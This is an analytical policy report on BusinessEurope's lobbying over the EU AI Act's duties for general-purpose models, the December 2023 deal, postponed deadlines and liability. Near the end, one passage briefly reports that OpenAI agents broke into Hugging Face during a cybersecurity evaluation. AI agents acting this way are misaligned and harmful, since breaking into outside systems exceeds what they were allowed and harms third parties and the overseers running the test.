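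Regulating AI by its use also depends on the use counting as high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that in late October the negotiators agreed in principle on filters that would let a company judge for itself that a system on the high-risk list posed no significant risk. A tool that ranks applicants would be unlikely to qualify for this exemption. But if its maker claimed the exemption anyway, and the law put no duties on models, neither the maker nor the model's developer would carry out the required checks until an authority stepped in.

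Industry's best argument for leaving most of the work to the small company is that the company knows more about how the model will be used. The German federation BDI made this case most carefully in its September paper, *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation*. It argued that a developer often cannot know what others will do with its model, since the possible applications may be unlimited, and cannot reduce risks it does not know about. BDI concluded that the duties should fall on whoever decides the system's purpose. In the example, the small company has the job descriptions, the sample CVs and the employers' requirements, and the developer does not. A tendency in the model that ruins a hiring tool may be harmless in software that translates repair manuals. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google made a similar point when it compared the proposed tier to studying how a car is produced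 instead of crash-testing it.

This is a good argument against asking developers to predict every use, but a weaker one against asking them to test for faults that are likely to appear in many uses. BDI first proposed limiting the developer's risk assessment to risks that were already known and could be concretely identified, which would have answered its own objection. In the same paragraph, it then asked for the main provision on that assessment to be deleted.

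Critics of the industry position replied that small companies cannot do the developer's part of the work. In Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), Jascha Bareis argued that security gaps and discriminatory biases in a foundation model can spread to the many applications built on it. Bareis wrote that the governments' plan would move all the costs of compliance and liability from the largest AI companies to thousands of smaller businesses, public agencies and users. Most of the costs would have fallen on those groups, though not all, given the mandatory model cards and the possibility of later sanctions. Parliament had given a similar reason in its recitals.

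Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, called it "myopic" to place all burdens on the companies that build applications. It pointed out that model developers often have the bargaining power to dictate contracts, so a small customer may be unable to negotiate for the information or help it needs. BDI had recognised the same problem in September, when it asked for protection against unfair contract terms for larger companies as well as small ones. Stanford CRFM proposed disclosure requirements for all foundation models, at minimal extra cost, and a separate tier for high-impact models, rather than heavy duties for everyone.

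Corporate Europe Observatory reports that a Stanford study found developers rarely gave adequate information about their data, computing power and deployment. This counts against model cards based on developers' existing practices and supports BusinessEurope's request for a legal obligation, though such an obligation would only help if the developer had run the relevant tests.

Opposition to self-regulation grew in the last days of November. In a letter quoted by Verfassungsblog, AI experts warned the German government on 28 November that dropping foundation models from the Act could make it a "historic failure". Two days earlier, the science and democracy organisation Atomium had written to Macron, Meloni and Scholz that companies might put profit before public safety, according to *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023). Davies also reports a poll for the campaign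 group Control AI in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, in which more than 80% of respondents wanted the companies that create models to be liable for damage. Table.Media reported on 30 November that Germany's data protection authorities had also called for the regulation of foundation models.

The CV example suggests that the small company and the developer should divide the testing. The small company should test how its tool treats applicants, because only it knows the task. The developer should test the model for common biases and security flaws, because it has the training data and can correct the model once for all its customers. BusinessEurope's own 2021 principle, that each duty should fall on a company able to fulfil it, leads to the same division.

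### Evidence of influence

BusinessEurope and the three governments used similar arguments, but this does not show that one persuaded the other. The statement of 29 November came too late to have shaped the non-paper. The federation's statement of November 2022 came early enough, but many others were making the same case. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. OpenAI had argued this before it released ChatGPT, and Aleph Alpha made the same argument to the German government. The governments' wording is therefore not enough to establish where they got the idea, or whether they came up with it themselves.

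The lobbying registers provide little further evidence of BusinessEurope's work on the AI Act. It declared between €6 million and €6.5 million in lobbying costs for 2023, according to LobbyFacts' *BUSINESSEUROPE* (2024), but that sum covers all its lobbying, including on trade and energy. None of its listed meetings that year with commissioners, their cabinets or directors-general gives AI as the subject. The listed subjects of a meeting on 16 November with Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner for the economy and trade, included "digitalisation", which may have included the AI Act. The federation's registration in December 2024 lists it as a member of a Commission expert group on AI and product safety.

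The list leaves out meetings with junior officials, who do much of the drafting. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory tried to fill this gap in May 2023 by asking the Commission for records of contacts between outside groups and three of its digital policy units. The correspondence in *Meetings on the AI Act* (Vranken, 2023) shows that the Commission missed several deadlines before it sent a reply with 16 attachments. Any influence on the non-paper most likely ran through national governments, so even complete Commission records would not cover it. BDI and MEDEF could speak to their own governments without going through BusinessEurope.

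Corporate Europe Observatory has the best evidence of business access in general. It counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outside groups in 2023, up to its November report, 84 of them with industry. It also obtained a Microsoft position paper dated 13 October, four days before the press reported the plan for tiers, that argued for covering only the most capable models. The paper is good evidence that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks, but not that Microsoft changed the result. The research does not mention BusinessEurope.

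Corporate Europe Observatory's explanation of the governments' position also shifted. In December 2023, its *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* called the "dramatic turnaround" a result of lobbying by Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. Three months later, it gave the decisive role to Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Both sets of companies could have contributed, but neither account gives BusinessEurope a role. There is no known evidence that the federation influenced the non-paper, such as a draft with its suggestions, minutes of a relevant meeting or testimony from an official who worked on the text.

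## The December 2023 agreement, BusinessEurope's reaction and how its warnings have fared

The trilogue that began at 3pm on Wednesday 6 December 2023 ended late on Friday 8 December. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, said in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023) that the talks lasted 37 hours.

Agence Europe reported that the negotiators had settled the rules for general-purpose AI by 1pm on Thursday, when they paused after 22 hours of talks. It judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed over the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy wanted. Parliament did win the principle that the law itself would put duties on model developers, but it gave up much of Article 28b, which would have made every developer reduce foreseeable risks.

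Under the agreement, all providers of GPAI models would have to document them, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. According to the European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, providers of models with systemic risk would also have to evaluate them, mitigate the risks and report serious incidents. These providers could rely on codes of practice to show compliance until the EU had technical standards for models. The AI Office, which Breton placed in his own department, would supervise them.

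### The final articles and the compromise of 28 November

The rules for GPAI models are in Articles 51 to 56 of the final Act. They keep the structure of the Presidency's compromise but change several important details.

| | Presidency text, 28 November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute that puts a model in the upper tier | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
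| 10,000 business users | Also puts a model in the upper tier | No automatic effect |
| Standardised evaluation | All GPAI models | Models with systemic risk |
| Marking of synthetic content | Duty on all model providers | Moved to the Act's general transparency rules |
| Open-source models | Presidency asked governments about an exemption | Exempt from documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk |
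| Presumption of compliance | From an approved code of practice | From a harmonised standard |

The compute threshold became stricter, falling to 10²⁵ operations. A supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would reach that in just under four months, compared with about three years for the old threshold. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act* points out that the new figure was also lower than the 10²⁶ at which a US executive order required developers to report to the government. It was already in *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), the draft for the first day of the trilogue. As in the November draft, Article 51 of the EU AI Act treats the threshold only as a presumption and lets the Commission designate other models.

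The rules on testing became more lenient for most developers. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires standardised evaluation only for models with systemic risk, whose providers must also conduct adversarial testing, or red-teaming. In the text published by the European Commission, Article 53 requires other providers to record the results of their evaluations but does not specify how to evaluate. The company with the CV-screening tool has a right to information about an ordinary model's limitations, but the developer may never have run the test that would have revealed the bias against career breaks.

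Harmonised standards also gained a larger role. A provider can rely on a code of practice only until a harmonised standard exists, after which a provider that complies with the standard is presumed to conform with the Act. This brought the rules for models closer to the EU's product-safety system, which BusinessEurope had blamed for several of the Act's problems.

### Which of BusinessEurope's requests the Act met

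Article 53 contains the obligation BusinessEurope had called essential. It requires developers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models and meet their own legal obligations. Negotiators removed the 28 November draft's exception for information that was "already widely available", but developers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. BusinessEurope can hardly take credit for the obligation, because the Presidency had put it in the compromise the day before the federation published its statement.

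The request for clearer definitions was partly successful. The Presidency had left the definition of "downstream provider" blank in its draft, but by 6 December the term was defined as any provider of an AI system that integrates a GPAI model. The definition of a GPAI model now required "significant generality", which is hard to measure. A proposed recital suggested that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, could meet this requirement.

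BusinessEurope's other requests failed. The Act kept "systemic risk" as another category of risk, and the revised Product Liability Directive still covered AI. Negotiators reached their deal nine days after BusinessEurope had warned them not to rush. The Act follows BusinessEurope's main principle, that the context of use should determine the requirements, for high-risk systems but not for models.

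### The reactions of December 2023 and March 2024

BusinessEurope (2023) responded on 11 December with a short statement by its director general, Markus J. Beyrer. He said Europe needed a rulebook on AI and called the deal "a positive step". But he found it worrying that negotiators had rushed such a complex law, and said many questions were still open and "the markets will remain confused". He said the potential lack of legal certainty, and the time needed to achieve it, could hamper investment in AI.

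The statement mentions neither foundation models nor duties for high-risk AI systems. BusinessEurope had criticised both before, so it probably still objected to them, but the "open questions" could concern any part of the Act. BusinessEurope does not appear to have published any other comment on the deal that month.

The digital industry's associations were much more specific. DigitalEurope complained in *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023) that a "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models" had turned an approach based on the uses of AI "on its head". DOT Europe (2023), which represents internet companies, called the deal a "significant departure" from the Act's risk-based framework. Its statement is dated 7 December, a day before the talks ended, so DOT Europe may have been reacting mainly to the agreement on general-purpose AI.

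Beyrer's complaint was closer to CCIA Europe's, in *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023), that negotiators had not discussed many critical parts in depth. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups on the other side of the debate, predicted that "the devil will be in the detail", and Beyrer said almost the same. According to Meyer's *A lot of people aren’t happy with Europe’s new AI Act* (2023), the network was worried about police use of facial recognition. Meyer attributes the haste to the approaching European elections, which could have derailed the law if the talks had continued into 2024.

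Three days earlier, Breton had claimed the opposite, that the negotiators had agreed on "clear definitions that give legal certainty to model developers". Neither he nor Beyrer could point to a finished text, because officials still had to work out the technical details.

When Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, BusinessEurope (2024) said that the Act "rightly maintains a risk-based framework" and would prevent national laws from diverging. This is surprising because the federation had written in November 2022 that broad regulation of general-purpose AI defied the logic of a risk-based approach. Beyrer did not mention the rules for models, and he may have been describing the Act as a whole, most of which does regulate uses. BusinessEurope may also have come to accept the upper tier as a kind of risk-based regulation.

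He now mainly criticised the amount of secondary legislation and guidance the Act would need, which he said raised "significant questions about legal certainty". In December he had hoped that the same kinds of rules would provide "a clearer direction". The two statements are compatible, since companies can be uncertain until guidance exists and still benefit from it afterwards. Events over the next two years tested this warning more directly than any of the others.

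### Late guidance and postponed deadlines

The duties on GPAI models applied from 2 August 2025. The draft of 6 December 2023 would have required codes of practice nine months before the rules they covered took effect. The AI Office was supposed to publish the code in early May 2025, according to Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). DLA Piper's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that it appeared on 10 July. Developers therefore had 23 days to study it before the duties applied.

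This supports BusinessEurope's warning, although the delay probably did less harm than the dates suggest. The code is voluntary, and the AI Office could not enforce the duties on new models for another year or on existing models for another two years, according to Malta's data protection authority in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

While companies were still waiting for the code, about 50 European business leaders asked for a two-year postponement of the rules for both GPAI models and high-risk systems. On 4 July a Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause or grace period, as IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports. BusinessEurope still called on 17 July for a grace period for the code of practice and a two-year extension of the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to MLex's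 *EU digital rulebook needs to be simplified, trade association says* (2025).

The paper behind these requests, BusinessEurope's *Simplifying the EU Digital Rulebook* (2025), gives more concrete examples than any of the federation's statements from 2022 and 2023. One concerns energy companies. AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure is high-risk, but the EU has no common list of what counts as critical. Governments had until July 2026 to identify critical entities, and the high-risk rules were due to apply in August, so a company could have had one month to work out which of its systems needed certification.

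Radio equipment is another example. BusinessEurope read the Act to mean that a product would not be high-risk if it followed harmonised standards and so did not need third-party testing. The Commission considered such a product high-risk whether or not it followed the standards. The paper also criticises EU laws for defining "risk" inconsistently, much as the federation had done in November 2023.

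On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Companies would have to apply the high-risk rules only once the necessary standards and support tools were in place, which would give them up to 16 more months, according to the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025). The Commission thus abandoned its July refusal for high-risk systems but maintained it for models.

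The amendment to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EUbusiness reports that retailers welcomed the new timetable as more realistic. BusinessEurope had asked for a two-year delay, but got 16 months for the first group and one year for the second.

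There were practical reasons for postponement. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, reports delays in naming national authorities and in publishing harmonised standards for high-risk systems. Some guidance is still unfinished. In December 2023, Parliament's negotiators secured a mandatory fundamental rights impact assessment for certain high-risk systems. Almost three years later, the Commission was still collecting comments on a draft template for it, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. BusinessEurope was right that much of the law would depend on documents that did not yet exist.

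### Whether the lobbying for delay added to the uncertainty

Another reading is that business groups helped cause the uncertainty they complained about. When the Act entered into force in August 2024, its dates were fixed. After the Commission proposed changing them, and until the institutions agreed on new ones, a company preparing for the August 2026 deadline could not know whether it would hold. A company that had prepared early might also have spent money sooner than necessary.

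The best evidence for this comes from CCIA Europe, which supported the delay. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on its later deciding that companies had enough support. CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that this mechanism "creates considerable legal uncertainty for businesses" and asked for fixed deadlines, which the final amendment contains. DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus* (2026) objected that the Commission had bundled a necessary postponement with other amendments, and DigitalEurope later asked for a separate proposal that the institutions could adopt quickly.

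The EU's own lateness, not lobbying, accounts for the missing standards. Without them, companies would not have known exactly how to comply even if the original dates had held. The push for delay did add to doubts about the timetable, but BusinessEurope's share in this is hard to measure. It said the Omnibus reflected "long-standing demands" of business owners, but many other companies and associations had made the same demands.

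The delay also has drawbacks for people outside industry. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews (2025) that under the proposals a biased model could cause someone to be refused a loan without their knowledge. In its statements on legal certainty, BusinessEurope considers companies and investors, but people who apply for loans or jobs also need to know when their protections begin.

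### Liability and investment

BusinessEurope's warning that the revised Product Liability Directive would lead to lawsuits is still untested. The EU adopted the directive, which covers software and AI, in October 2024 as Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law, so no lawsuits could have started under the new rules before then.

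There is no sound evidence on whether the Act has reduced investment in AI. In March 2024 Beyrer questioned the Commission's assumption that AI investment in the EU would reach between €30 billion and €65 billion by 2025. The actual total would not show the Act's effect, because investment also depends on interest rates, energy prices and the supply of venture capital. A proper test would have to estimate how much companies would have invested without the Act.

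Individual cases are weak evidence. On the day of Beyrer's first statement, Meyer reported that Mistral had raised €385 million at a valuation of $2 billion, led by the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed. The investors must have negotiated the deal while the rules for models were still in dispute, so the uncertainty did not deter them. But Mistral was one of Europe's most prominent start-ups, and smaller companies may have found it harder to raise money. Kroet and Genovese (2025) report that in September 2025 Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on European competitiveness, called the Act "a source of uncertainty" and wanted a pause. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, though it carries weight in Brussels.

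### Duties on models since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on new GPAI models since August 2026. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies changed their safety practices afterwards. In one well-known incident, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

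This incident is a problem for the argument that risk comes only from use. No customer had chosen a high-risk purpose for the agents, and the company best placed to prevent the attack was the one that had developed them and was testing them. Even if testing counts as a use, as a defender of BusinessEurope's position could argue, it is not one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, so a law confined to those uses would have given the Commission little basis for its questions.

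It is too early to say how well the duties work. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify figures such as the computing power used in training.

BusinessEurope has not publicly withdrawn its objections to duties on models, but it has turned its attention to high-risk rules and deadlines. In July 2025 it asked for a grace period for the code, not repeal. In its *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025), it welcomed the "flexibility given to the AI Act implementation" and did not mention models.

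Other industry groups made the same shift. On 12 March 2026 nearly 50 associations signed DigitalEurope's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), calling for a quick postponement and for sectoral laws to govern AI in products those laws already cover. The statement contains no objection to the rules for GPAI models, although DigitalEurope had attacked them in 2023. BusinessEurope, MEDEF and Confindustria did not sign, but BDI and the main business confederations of Sweden and Finland did.

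Because of the postponement, the developer of a model can have to comply before the company that uses it in a high-risk product, although BusinessEurope wanted the law to regulate uses. In the CV-screening example, the developer of the language model must comply with its duties by 2 August 2027 at the latest, even if it released the model before the rules applied. The company that sells the screening tool does not have to meet the high-risk requirements until December 2027.
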